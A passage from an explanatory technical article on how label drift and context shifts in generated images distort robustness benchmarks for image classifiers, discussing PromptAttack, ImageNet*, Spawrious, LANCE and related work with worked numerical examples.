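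These rates may not carry over to generated images. The algorithm flagged photographs because a classifier disagreed with their labels, which would tend to make q low. But Northcutt and colleagues suspect that large classifiers reproduce patterns of mislabelling, and a generator's mistakes need not follow the same patterns as human annotators' mistakes. A value between 5% and 20% seems a reasonable first guess, which a tester can replace with a measurement after checking even a hundred out-of-class images.

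### A reversed ranking

If every classifier had the same q, label drift would lower all their scores and multiply the differences between them by 1 − d, but their order would stay the same. The order can change when q differs between classifiers.

Take a test set in which 20% of the images are out-of-class, and two invented classifiers:

| | Accuracy on images that kept their class (a) | Rate of answering the requested class on drifted images (q) | Measured accuracy |
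|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.730 |
| Model 2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.764 |

Model 1 is better than Model 2 at recognising the requested class and at detecting when an image shows something else. It still scores 3.4 points lower on the test, because Model 2 gains 6 points from out-of-class images that it labels wrongly and Model 1 gains only 1.

The reversal doesn't need as much drift as this. Model 2 comes out ahead whenever

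d × (0.30 − 0.05) > (1 − d) × (0.90 − 0.88)

which holds for any drift share above about 7.4%. The 0.30 is higher than any of the three rates quoted from Northcutt and colleagues. With q at 0.15 instead, Model 2 would need a drift share of about 17% to overtake.

Northcutt and colleagues observed something similar with real photographs. On the unaltered ImageNet test set, correcting or removing the wrong labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 classifiers. They then randomly removed correctly labelled photographs to increase the share of mislabelled ones. Once that share passed about 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. Anyone choosing between the two by the original labels would have picked the worse classifier for that test set.

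Label drift is more serious for a benchmark that compares classifiers than a uniform penalty would be, because classifiers that separate similar breeds well lose the most. They rarely output the requested class when the picture shows a different one.

### When only the drift share is known

Estimating d is fairly simple: someone who knows the breeds looks at a random sample of the images and counts those that show the wrong one. If the tester has no estimate of q, the value of a still has limits, since q must lie between 0 and 1. Rearranging the formula for measured accuracy gives a = (A − dq)/(1 − d), so

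(A − d)/(1 − d) ≤ a ≤ A/(1 − d)

with any value below 0 raised to 0 and any value above 1 lowered to 1. The upper limit applies if the classifier never outputs the requested class on an out-of-class image, and the lower limit if it always does.

In the golden retriever example, A is 0.7375 and d is 0.15, so a lies between 0.691 and 0.868. With a baseline accuracy of 0.90, the context effect is between 3.2 and 20.9 points. This range is wide, but it is entirely above zero, so there is some context effect. The effect could be as large as the measured drop of 16.25 points only if the classifier often gave the requested class to images of the wrong breed.

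Even a rough upper limit on q narrows the range considerably. If the tester can show that q is at most 0.20, the lower limit for a rises to 0.832, and the context effect is between 3.2 and 6.8 points. The tester also needs only an upper limit on d, not its exact value, because the range for a drift share of 15% contains the ranges for all smaller shares.

The theory behind such limits comes from economics. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Horowitz and Manski showed in 1995 that data containing a known share of bad observations can still place limits on an average, provided the share is below one. They treated errors that occur independently of the true values separately from errors that don't.

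The value a describes only the images that kept their class, but the tester may want to know what the classifier's accuracy would have been if the generator had drawn every image correctly. The two values are the same if drift is unrelated to difficulty. They differ if the generator goes wrong mainly on prompts that would also have produced hard images, and the accuracy with every image drawn correctly then lies between A − d and A + d. In the example these limits are 0.5875 and 0.8875, so the context effect could be anywhere from 1.25 to 31.25 points.

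### The median as a remedy

Metzen and colleagues used the median loss because a few out-of-class images could dominate the average. The median depends only on the middle one or two values, so a few extreme losses have little influence on it.

Suppose that a classifier gives "golden retriever" a probability of 0.90 on every real golden retriever and 0.05 on every other breed. The losses are then 0.10 and 0.95. For a prompt with 16 images, the results depend on how many are out-of-class:

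| Out-of-class images | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.472 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 9 | 0.578 | 0.950 |

Three out-of-class images more than double the mean but leave the median unchanged. The median works with up to seven. With nine, it indicates a severe failure even though the classifier has done nothing wrong, and it is further from the truth than the mean. This limit of one half is a general property of the median, and *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) notes the same threshold for data with missing values.

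When the drift share is below one half, the median gives good but incomplete protection, because real losses vary from image to image. If all the out-of-class images have higher losses than the rest, the overall median falls at the 59th percentile of the correctly drawn images when the drift share is 15%, and at the 83rd percentile when it is 40%, so the prompt looks somewhat harder than it is.

The median can also hide real failures, because it discards a minority of high losses whatever their cause. A classifier that fails badly on six real golden retrievers out of 16 has the same median loss as one that fails on none. A tester can't use the median to measure a context effect of 5 points, and if the tester records only right and wrong answers, it shows only whether most were right. Metzen and colleagues designed it to rank prompts, and it doesn't replace an estimate of d and q.

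Searching many prompts increases the risk of a false alarm. If each image had an independent 30% chance of being out-of-class, about 2.6% of prompts would produce nine or more out-of-class images out of 16. A search over 1,230 prompts would include about 32 such prompts, and PromptAttack would place them near the top of its list. If the chance were 15%, the expected number would be about 0.2. Real drift is unlikely to be so even, since some settings should affect an animal much more than others. A setting that turns most retrievers into huskies would produce a false alarm however many images the tester generated.

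Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that PromptAttack can report a false error when most images for a prompt are out-of-class, and that detecting this reliably takes something like a person checking the images. In their experiments, modest changes to the prompt, such as the extra weight on the class word, were enough to prevent it. That is plausible for minivans, but much less so for obscure species. In the larger of the two tests in *TaxaAdapter*, which covered 1,103 species, a classifier recognised the requested species in only 1.24% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.86% of those from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Some of those failures were the classifier's, but if most were the generator's, the median would show an error for nearly every species before the tester had added any setting.

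## ImageNet*: learned class words and the plate on the grass

PromptAttack kept its minivans recognisable by giving the word "minivan" extra weight. That works only if the generator's pictures for a class name look like the dataset's pictures of that class, and for some ImageNet classes they don't. Vendrow and colleagues therefore replaced the class name with a new word learned from the dataset's photographs.

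They wanted to make images that match ImageNet except for one requested change. For example, a picture of a plate with utensils should have the plates, backgrounds, camera angles and zoom usual in ImageNet, with utensils added. They call any method of getting such images for a dataset a dataset interface. The images should show the requested change, contain the object as it appears in the dataset, and be quick enough to obtain for many classes and settings.

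ImageNet* is Vendrow and colleagues' dataset interface for ImageNet, built on Stable Diffusion. They released 1,000 learned words, one for each class, and a benchmark of generated images in 23 settings, colours and styles, with 50 images per class in each.

### Learning a word for a class

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion to let people put their own cat or a favourite toy into generated pictures. The method adds a new token, S, to the text encoder's vocabulary and searches for its embedding, v, the list of numbers that best represents the example pictures. At each step, the program adds noise to an example picture, uses the network to predict that noise given a neutral prompt such as "a photo of S", and adjusts v to reduce the error. This is the usual training objective for diffusion models, but the rest of the generator stays fixed.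 Gal and colleagues typically used three to five pictures of one thing in varied poses or settings, and ran 5,000 steps. They started v from the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat".

Vendrow and colleagues applied the method to whole classes. For each class, they ran 3,000 steps on its ImageNet training photographs, about 1,300 on average. They could then prompt for "a photo of S in the grass", where S was the learned word for ImageNet's plates.

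A learned word can also pick up context. The neutral prompts don't mention the food on ImageNet's plates, so only v can account for it, and here the researchers wanted that. But if many of the husky photographs have snow in them, the word for "husky" can pick up the snow too. The baseline huskies would then already be standing in snow, and a test of huskies in snow would underestimate the drop. According to *Decoupled Guidance* (2026), words learned in the standard way contain information about the subject's surroundings. *Towards More Accurate Personalized Image Generation* (2025) addresses the problem by learning a second word to absorb the background.

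### Two CLIP filters

Stable Diffusion sometimes leaves out the object or the setting, so Vendrow and colleagues checked every image with CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a caption. For a plate on grass, one filter compares the image with "a photo of a plate" and the other with "a photo in the grass". The benchmark keeps only images that pass both.

For the class filter, the researchers measured how well each class's real validation photographs fit the caption, and set the threshold at the 20th percentile. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so about ten fall below the threshold. The researchers chose the threshold for the setting by looking at a few generated images around each of several percentiles and taking the lowest percentile at which every image they inspected showed the setting.

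The class filter should catch a picture that contains grass and no plate. It is less suited to telling breeds apart, because it compares each picture with only one caption. In an invented example, the threshold for golden retrievers is 0.25, and a picture of a husky scores 0.26 against "a photo of a golden retriever" but would score 0.31 against "a photo of a Siberian husky". The picture passes because the filter computes only the first score. Dünkel and colleagues later measured how often CLIP filters make mistakes.

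The filter also depends on ImageNet's labels being right. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) had an expert relabel the validation photographs of four weasel-like classes. Only one of the 50 photographs labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and 80% showed domestic ferrets. The threshold for black-footed ferrets therefore comes mostly from pictures of domestic ferrets, so a generated domestic ferret would probably pass the filter under that label.

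The learned word has the same problem, because the training photographs contain many of the same errors. The word may well produce images of domestic ferrets, and a classifier trained on ImageNet may well label them "black-footed ferret", which the test would mark as correct. A test set can therefore contain the wrong species even if it closely matches ImageNet.

### The plate on the grass

The paper's main example uses ResNet50, a common ImageNet classifier. On images that Stable Diffusion made from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", its accuracy was only 2%. The learned word gave a very different result:

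| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name, plate in the grass | 2% |
| Learned word, no setting | 90% |
| Learned word, in the grass | 75% |
| Learned word, empty plate | 6% |

The plates Stable Diffusion generates almost always lack the food that is usual in ImageNet, even when the prompt doesn't mention grass. When Vendrow and colleagues used the learned word to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%, which suggests that the missing food caused most of the failure. To test this explanation further, they photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass. They show the classifier's prediction for each photograph, which supports the explanation, but they don't give an accuracy to compare with the other results.

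Grass therefore seems to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. The true drop could be smaller, because the researchers don't say how many of the learned-word plates on grass had food on them. If grass had no effect but 18% of those plates were empty, accuracy would also be about 75% (0.82 × 90% + 0.18 × 6%). Food alone isn't enough to make a plate recognisable, since accuracy also dropped sharply for plates with blueberries.

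A tester who compared the 2% with the 90% would wrongly blame grass for a drop of 88 points. If the tester instead used baseline images made from the class name, those plates would be empty too, and the baseline accuracy might be around 6%. The measured drop would then be 4 points, and the tester would wrongly conclude that grass hardly matters. Subtracting a baseline can't recover the effect of grass when the classifier already fails on nearly every baseline image.

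#### Is an empty plate still a plate?

An empty plate is still a plate in ordinary English, so the labels are true, ResNet50 really has failed, and the missing food is a within-class shift. This shift misleads a tester much as label drift does, because in both cases the generator has changed something it wasn't asked to change and the tester attributes the failure to the new setting. Removing out-of-class images removes the effect of label drift, but not the effect of missing food, which lowers accuracy on correctly labelled images. A CLIP filter is unlikely to help, since an empty plate fits the caption "a photo of a plate" very well.

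ImageNet's "plate" class appears to mean the meal rather than the dish, and by that definition an empty plate is out-of-class. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, which has several meanings for "plate", including a dish for food and a main course served on one. In ImageNet's class list, the identification number for "plate" falls among foods such as guacamole and consommé, far from objects such as "plate rack".

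This would also explain the food, since the people who checked ImageNet's photographs saw the definition of each class. *Towards Bottom-Up Analysis of Social Food*, a 2016 paper on food pictures from social media, had already used a network's "plate" class to pick out photographs of food, because pictures of plates almost always contained some.

On this reading, the prompt "a photo of a plate" failed for the same reason "papillon" did, because the generated images showed another meaning of the name. The learned word avoided this problem because it was learned from the photographs, so nobody had to know which meaning the ImageNet label had.

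Clearer class names are an easier remedy, but they solve only part of the problem. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports that a classifier with 80.8% accuracy on real ImageNet photographs scored 68.5% on Stable Diffusion images made from WordNet's names for the classes. Disambiguating the names raised this to 72.2%, which closed 3.7 points of the 12.3-point gap. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from classes like "whiskey jug", where the name is clear enough but ImageNet's photographs mostly show one kind, a clay jar with a distinctive label.

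### Wolves, pets and aircraft

Vendrow and colleagues found that the plain class name could also produce the wrong kind of animal, such as the wrong subspecies of wolf. ImageNet has separate classes for the timber wolf and the white (Arctic) wolf, so an Arctic wolf labeled as a timber wolf has the wrong label, but a slightly different grey wolf may still fit the timber wolf class. The paper illustrates the mismatch with pictures and doesn't count how often it happened.

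Learned words ought to be most useful for fine-grained classes. The researchers say their method can match a particular dog breed even if the generator doesn't associate that breed with any description. They show golden retrievers in a variety of settings. They also learned words for two fine-grained datasets, of pet breeds and aircraft models, starting every word from "pet" or "airplane" because a label such as "E-170" might confuse the generator. They then made example pictures of sleeping pets and of aircraft flying through clouds, without applying the CLIP filters. They didn't have a breed expert or a specialised classifier check the pictures, so the examples don't show how often a learned word produces the right breed.

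One learned word may not always be enough. The objective averages the error over the whole picture, and the muzzle that distinguishes two breeds may take up only a small part of it. The program also learns each word from photographs of one class, without comparing them with similar classes. Because the generator stays fixed, a new word can probably add only details that the generator can already produce.

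*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) likewise reports that textual inversion can have limited fidelity for fine-grained concepts, and that a common extension also adjusts the generator's own network. *Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model* (2024) uses this extension for birds, replacing each species name with a learned word followed by "bird". Vendrow and colleagues mention DreamBooth, which also retrains the generator, as an alternative. It can capture a subject better than a learned word can, but may make the generator worse at drawing other things.

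*Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) measures how often a classifier recognises the requested species in generated images, the kind of measurement ImageNet* lacks. When Stable Diffusion drew birds from their species names, a bird classifier recognised the requested species in 39.7% of the images. With learned words, the figure rose to 57.9%. Unlike in ImageNet*, a bird classifier guided the learning of the words, which may somewhat inflate the second figure. Even so, about two in five images still failed. The results suggest that learned words can help considerably with similar species but may leave many errors.

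None of these methods directly prevents a setting from changing the animal. A learned word passes through the same text encoder and cross-attention as any other word, so "in the snow" can still affect the dog. If the learned word affects the picture more strongly than the breed's name did, the snow should be less likely to change the breed, but Vendrow and colleagues didn't measure breed accuracy with and without snow.

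### What the pass rates count

The share of images that passed the CLIP filters varied widely:

| Requested change | Images that passed |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the snow | 73.2% |
| In the water | 60.1% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| With a person | 29.9% |

A snow image can fail because it shows the wrong object or because it doesn't show enough snow, so the 26.8% failure rate for snow images is not a drift rate. Only the baseline figure comes from the class filter alone, since a baseline image has no setting to check.

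The choice of thresholds makes the figures even harder to interpret. The researchers set the threshold for each setting at a percentile of the generated images' own scores, so the percentile they chose determined how many images would fail. If they had picked the 20th percentile for snow, 20% of the snow images would have failed the setting filter. Between 6.8% and 26.8% could then have failed the class filter, depending on how many images failed both. The low figure for rain may mostly reflect a strict choice of percentile.

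Even a separate figure for the class filter wouldn't give the share of images whose class had drifted. By design, the filter rejects about 20% of the real validation photographs, and most of those rejected probably have correct labels. It rejected only 7.4% of the generated baseline images, so by CLIP's measure these fit their captions better than real photographs do. Some of the rejected images must show the right class in an unusual way, and a husky passes if it fits the caption "a photo of a golden retriever" well enough.

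The released material includes all the images, a record of which ones failed, and code that calculates the two CLIP scores separately. For a better analysis, a tester could use it to measure how the class score changes from one setting to another, and then have a breed expert look at a sample of the dogs that passed.

#### Scoring the images that remain

Filtering removes more images from some classes than from others. Vendrow and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy for each class, average the results, and compare each setting with baseline images of the same classes. This keeps the mix of classes from distorting the drop in accuracy the way it did in the example with buses and terriers.

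ImageNet* leaves out any class with fewer than five remaining images in a setting, so it may exclude the classes that are hardest to generate. For a class with exactly five, each image changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points. The average over hundreds of classes can still be fairly precise, but a result for one breed in the rain could mean very little.

The researchers also plotted many classifiers' accuracy in each setting against their baseline accuracy and fitted a line. A slope of 1 means that a classifier that is one point better on the baseline images tends to be one point better in the new setting. Lighting changes had lower slopes than background changes, so improvements on baseline images carried over less well to unusual light.

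Label drift that got past the filters would also lower the slope. If 15% of the images in a setting were out-of-class, and every classifier output the requested class on those images at the same rate, a true slope of 1 would be measured as 0.85. The slope would be lower still if better classifiers were less likely to output the requested class on the wrong breed. A low slope is therefore weak evidence about classifiers until someone has checked the images for label drift.

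### Could the crowd workers tell breeds apart?

Vendrow and colleagues also had people check the images through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and one label, such as "golden retriever" or "on the beach", and selected every image that fitted it. Five workers judged each grid. The images came from ImageNet*, the Bing search engine and LAION-5B, with real ImageNet photographs as a control. The study covered baseline images and five changes: night, blue, beach, snow and sketch.

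Workers selected ImageNet* images more often than Bing images, both for the object and for the requested change. The LAION images showed the change about as well but more often lacked the object. Filtering the ImageNet* images with CLIP raised the selection rates for both. These results are good evidence that the method usually produces roughly the right object in the right setting, and that the filters remove some of the failures.

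It is much weaker evidence about breeds. Selecting the golden retrievers in a grid is easy when the other pictures show no dog, but difficult when some show a similar breed. The study didn't test whether the workers could make such distinctions. ImageNet's original checkers had a similar task and weren't given similar classes to choose from. Kisel and colleagues think that labelling the "tiger cat" photographs consistently is "probably impossible for MTurkers", and their expert judged that only 44% of the validation photographs labelled "weasel" were labelled correctly.

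An average over all classes could also hide the problem. If 30% of the images for the 120 dog breeds showed the wrong breed and the workers noticed every one, the average selection rate over all 1,000 classes would fall by only 3.6 points.

The real ImageNet photographs in the grids show how often workers accept a picture that is supposed to fit the label. Measuring label drift also requires knowing how often they accept one that nearly fits. The researchers could have measured this by adding real photographs of Labradors to the golden retriever grids. If workers had selected half of the Labradors, their approval of a generated golden retriever would have been weak evidence of its breed.

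## Spawrious: four dog breeds on six generated backgrounds

ImageNet* tests classifiers that learned from real photographs. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues generated the training images as well as the test images. The classes are four dog breeds and the backgrounds include snow, so this benchmark comes closest to the golden retriever example. But label drift works differently here, because a classifier can learn the generator's mistakes.

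### Breeds, backgrounds and prompts

The breeds are bulldog, corgi, dachshund and Labrador, and the backgrounds are desert, jungle, mountain, beach, snow and "dirt", which is a park with puddles and bushes. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 152,064 images, an average of 6,336 for each of the 24 pairs of breed and background.

Each prompt starts with the dog, as in "one brown labrador sitting", followed by the place, the weather or time of day, and style words such as "cinematic" and "masterpiece". The fur is black, brown, white or unspecified. The code released with *Spawrious* contains the full wording for each place. The snow prompts also include a cabin and a snowball, and the beach prompts describe the dog playing fetch, so a new background can change the dog's pose even if the breed stays the same.

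Some of these choices should limit drift. The four breeds are familiar and have distinctive shapes, so their names probably affect the generator strongly. The prompt names the dog before the place, so "snowy" can't alter the encoding of "labrador" in this generator's text encoder, although it can still affect the dog at later stages. Three-quarters of the prompts also name a fur colour, which gives the scene less influence over the coat. But white corgis are rare, so a request for one might produce some other dog in any setting.

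### What the filter checked

Stable Diffusion sometimes left out the dog, so the researchers ran the images through a captioning model and kept only those whose captions contained important keywords. The paper gives "dog" as an example of a keyword, and it is the only one in the released code. A comment in the code mentions keywords for both the object and the background, but the script includes none for the background.

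The filter therefore checked that the caption mentioned a dog, but it didn't check the breed or the setting. A husky captioned "a dog standing in the snow" would pass under the label "labrador". The script counts the batches it discards, but the paper doesn't report that number, so readers can't tell how often the generator failed to draw a dog.

The paper reports no human check of the finished images, and its checklist marks the questions about human participants as not applicable. The researchers tried dozens of backgrounds before choosing six, so they presumably looked at many pictures, but they don't report how many showed the correct breed.

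A human check can find many errors that an automatic filter misses. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) generated pairs of images from captions that differed by one noun, such as "remote" and "toy", and filtered them with CLIP. Annotators then chose which of the two captions better fitted each of the 34,820 remaining images. They chose the intended caption for 73% of the images, the other caption for 13%, and neither for 10%. These figures don't estimate the error rate in *Spawrious*, because the method forces the two images in a pair to look alike, which may cause some of the errors.

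### How the splits work

If Labradors nearly always stand in snow during training, a classifier can identify them by the snow. *Spawrious* tests for this by moving each breed to another background. It has six splits, each with its own training and test pairings. Three are one-to-one, meaning that each breed has its own main background in training. The hard one-to-one split looks like this:

| Breed | Main training background | Test background |
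|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle |

Every breed also appears on a beach, in 3% of its images in one training set and 13% in another. A training method can use these exceptions as some evidence that the main background isn't a reliable guide to the breed.

In the three many-to-many splits, bulldogs and dachshunds share two training backgrounds, while Labradors and corgis share two others. The test swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs of breeds. In training, the background always narrows the choice to the correct pair, with no exceptions to weaken the pattern, but it doesn't distinguish between the two breeds in that pair. In the test, it always indicates the wrong pair.

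Each type of split has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The difficulty levels depend on how well an ordinary classifier performed, as *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) also explains. *Spawrious* gives no theoretical reason why one set of pairings should be harder than another. Drift in the test images could partly explain the difference.

In the code, the many-to-many split called "m2m_hard" puts Labradors and corgis on snow and beach backgrounds in training, and bulldogs and dachshunds on them in testing. The paper's list of splits calls these pairings the easy version, but the paper's example of an error on the hard split, a bulldog in snow labelled "Labrador", fits the code. Anyone studying the effect of snow should check which pairings a result refers to.

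### Results

The researchers compared ordinary training with five methods meant to produce more robust classifiers. These are the accuracies for a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet:

| Split | Ordinary training | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 89.7% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 80.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 85.8% |
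| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 67.8% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 68.9% |

No method scored above 70% on either the hard or the medium many-to-many split, and the medium split was slightly harder by these figures. Every method scored 98–99% on new images with the same pairings of breed and background as in training.

Models tended to mistake a dog for the breed that had appeared on the same background in training. On the hard one-to-one split, the most common mistake with ordinary training was labeling dachshunds as Labradors. The test dachshunds stand in snow, as the Labradors did in training.

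Later methods have passed 70% accuracy, and the abstract of a 2025 workshop version of *Spawrious* omits that figure. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and reached 74.9% on the hard many-to-many split, so the low scores of 2023 partly reflect how the researchers trained their classifiers. Pasting dogs from the training images onto other backgrounds raised accuracy to 85.7%. CLIP scored 92.8% without training on *Spawrious*.

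### When a classifier learns the drift

Suppose the generator has learned to associate huskies with snow and gives every breed in snow some husky features, such as pricked ears and a grey coat. In training on the hard one-to-one split, only dogs labelled "Labrador" would have these features, so a classifier could learn to treat them as signs of a Labrador. This could happen whether the change amounts to a within-class shift or to label drift.

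If a dachshund in snow has the same features, this classifier may label it "Labrador". The researchers would attribute the error to the snowy background, but part of the cause would be in the dog's pixels.

Drift of this kind affects the two accuracy figures differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the snow images for every breed show a husky. A classifier trained on the images of Labradors in snow learns to label the huskies "Labrador", so its accuracy on new images from that set could still be 99%. In the images of dachshunds in snow, it also labels every husky "Labrador", and each one counts as an error. If it gets 80% of the real dachshunds right, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is 16 points lower than it would be without drift.

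The high accuracy on familiar pairings is not evidence that the labels are right, because a classifier could reach 99% even if every image labeled "Labrador in snow" showed a husky, as long as the mistake was consistent.

To separate the two causes, a tester could cut out dachshunds that the generator drew in snow and others that it drew in a desert, then paste both groups onto both backgrounds. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

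| | Labelled "Labrador" on desert | Labelled "Labrador" on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dachshunds drawn in a desert | 2% | 22% |
| Dachshunds drawn in snow | 10% | 30% |

Here the snowy background adds 20 percentage points, whichever dogs are on it. Dogs drawn in snow add another 8 points on either background. Some of those 8 points could come from snow on the fur or bluish light, so the tester would still have to look at the dogs to see whether their breed had changed.

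### Evidence on drift in Spawrious

Nobody appears to have published this experiment or a count of the breeds in the images, but several later results provide indirect evidence.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, tested SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, without training it on *Spawrious*. Choosing among the four breed names, SigLIP2 picked the requested breed for 95.33% of the whole images and 96.46% of the images cropped to the dog. They compare these results with earlier ones from the easy one-to-one split, so they probably used that split's test images, a quarter of which show dachshunds in snow.

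An accuracy of 96.46% limits how common drift can be. If d is the drift share and q is the rate at which the model outputs the requested class on out-of-class images, the formula for measured accuracy implies that d(1 − q) is at most 3.54%. If the generator drew a corgi instead of a dachshund, SigLIP2 would rarely choose "dachshund", so q would be low. At q = 0.2, the drift share is at most 4.4%. Swaps among the four breeds are therefore probably rare in these images.

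The result is much less informative about huskies, because "husky" wasn't one of the options. SigLIP2 had to give any husky one of the four names, and it may often have chosen the requested one. If q is 0.8, the limit on the drift share rises to about 18%.

An average can also hide low accuracy on one pair of breed and background. Roder and Schweighofer report that CLIP's accuracy on its worst pair was 79.6% on both the easy and the hard one-to-one splits. Those splits share three test pairs (dachshunds in snow, Labradors in a desert and corgis in a jungle), so the worst pair is presumably one of these. CLIP may be misclassifying correctly labelled pictures, or some pictures may show the wrong breed. Someone who knows dogs could probably tell which by looking at a hundred of the pictures.

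A cue in the dog's own pixels would remain after a background swap, and could explain part of the gap between the 85.7% on the hard many-to-many split and the 98–99% on familiar pairings. A poor cut-out could also explain part of the gap, by leaving some of the old background around the dog. Roder and Schweighofer got better results from more accurate outlines on their own set of generated vehicles.

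A result from Janouskova and colleagues suggests that any such cue was weak on the easy one-to-one split. Their ResNet-50 scored 80.90% on whole images, but 96.38% when they trained and tested it on images cropped to the dog. In that split, the training images show corgis in snow and the test images show dachshunds in snow. If the classifier had learned to treat husky features as a sign of a corgi, it should have mislabelled many of the dachshunds even after cropping. But even if all its errors were on dachshunds in snow, it mislabelled only about 14% of them. This result is fairly good evidence that the dogs' own pixels caused few of the errors on that split. It doesn't show that the dogs lack husky features, because a dachshund's short legs and long body may be enough to identify it whatever its coat looks like.

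*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compresses a training set into a few artificial images that keep the information useful to a given model. The images made with MoCo-v3, which reached only 37% on the *Spawrious* test, showed only the backgrounds clearly, while those made with DINO-v2, which reached 81%, showed the correct breeds. This supports the usual explanation that MoCo-v3 did poorly because it relied on backgrounds, but the dogs are abstract, so the images are unlikely to reveal a slightly wrong muzzle or coat.

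*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) measures how much a classifier relies on context. With ordinary training, context contributed about 45% on *Spawrious* and 46% on Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. Waterbirds can't contain this kind of drift because no text-to-image model drew the birds. The similar figures don't suggest that the shortcut in *Spawrious* is in the animal unusually often, but the comparison is weak because the datasets differ in many other ways. The measure also can't separate a dog's real breed features from features that the generator added because of a snowy background.

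Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) audit such benchmarks in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, but their audit doesn't settle the question either. They cite *Spawrious* without testing it. Their criteria are whether ordinary training fails on some groups of images, whether different methods get different scores, and whether similar benchmarks rank the methods alike. A benchmark with many images of the wrong breed could easily meet the first two.

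Checking the breeds directly would take little work. If an expert looked at 300 randomly chosen snow images and found no wrong breed, then very likely fewer than 1% of all the snow images would show the wrong breed.

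## LANCE and ObjectCompose: did the background change or the monkey?

Nobody had confirmed the breed of any dog in *Spawrious*, but a tester who edits real ImageNet photographs starts with labels that people have already checked. If a photograph shows a howler monkey and the tester changes only the leaves around it, the label "howler monkey" stays true. Changing only the leaves is difficult, however. LANCE has an image model regenerate the whole picture, including the monkey. ObjectCompose and an earlier benchmark, ImageNet-E, keep the animal fixed and repaint everything else.

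### How LANCE edits a photograph

LANCE edits a photograph by changing one element of its caption, which is at least 20 words long. The element can be the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the kind of image (for example, "photo" becomes "painting"). A language model makes these changes. Prabhu and colleagues trained it on about 600 example edits collected from GPT-3.5.

LANCE then uses Stable Diffusion to make a picture from the edited caption. It works backwards from the photograph to a noisy starting point from which the model can rebuild the photograph almost exactly, then removes the noise using the new caption. To preserve the layout, LANCE reuses the photograph's self-attention maps, which record how strongly each region draws on the others, for a fraction f of the denoising steps. A high f keeps the new picture close to the photograph.

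Large changes, such as new weather or a new background, need a small f. LANCE tries six values from 0.4 to 0.9 and uses CLIP to choose among the results. With a small f, the image model generates more of the picture without the photograph's layout to guide it, so LANCE constrains the animal least in the edits that matter most for a context test.

### What the text check covers

LANCE's check on the class word works well for captions. Prabhu and colleagues reviewed 500 edited captions by hand and found that the check caught 98.4% of the edits that would have made the label false. It missed a few, including one that replaced a typewriter with a painting in the caption of a photograph labelled "space bar".

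An edited image can fail to match its label even when the edited caption still does. In the caption of one photograph from the "miniskirt" class, the language model changed "a woman" to "a middle-aged woman", which should leave the label true. The image model also changed her clothes, presumably to something more typical of middle-aged women in its training photographs. ResNet-50's probability for "miniskirt" fell from 99% to 9%. If the new skirt is no longer a miniskirt, this is label drift, and no check on the caption could have caught it.

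LANCE also uses CLIP to compare the change between the old and new pictures with the change between their captions. This should catch an edit in which the leaves stay green although the new caption describes them as orange. It is less likely to catch an edit that turns the leaves orange but also slightly changes the monkey.

Some captions don't name the species. One photograph of a howler monkey has a caption that begins "a black monkey sitting on top of a tree". When Stable Diffusion redraws this monkey, the prompt doesn't distinguish a howler from other black monkeys, so the species depends on what the model carries over from the photograph.

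### Howler monkeys and orange leaves

Prabhu and colleagues tested LANCE on 15 ImageNet classes that Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) chose in *Hard ImageNet* for their strong background cues. For each of these classes, the five internal features that contributed most to a ResNet-50's answer all responded to something other than the object. The classes include the howler monkey, the dog sled, the seat belt and the snorkel. They are useful for testing reliance on context, but they aren't typical of ImageNet.

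For one photograph, ResNet-50 gave "howler monkey" a probability of 99%. After LANCE turned the leaves orange, the model gave "spider monkey" 73% and "howler monkey" 23%. Edits that changed a colour in howler monkey pictures shifted the probability of the correct class by an average of 40 percentage points. Prabhu and colleagues interpret this as high sensitivity to the colour of the background.

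The 40-point figure averages absolute changes, so a rise in probability counts the same as a fall. The researchers found it by grouping similar edits and looking at the groups with the largest changes. A group would also rank near the top if the image model had redrawn many of its monkeys. The whole test has only 54 edited howler monkey pictures, counting every kind of edit.

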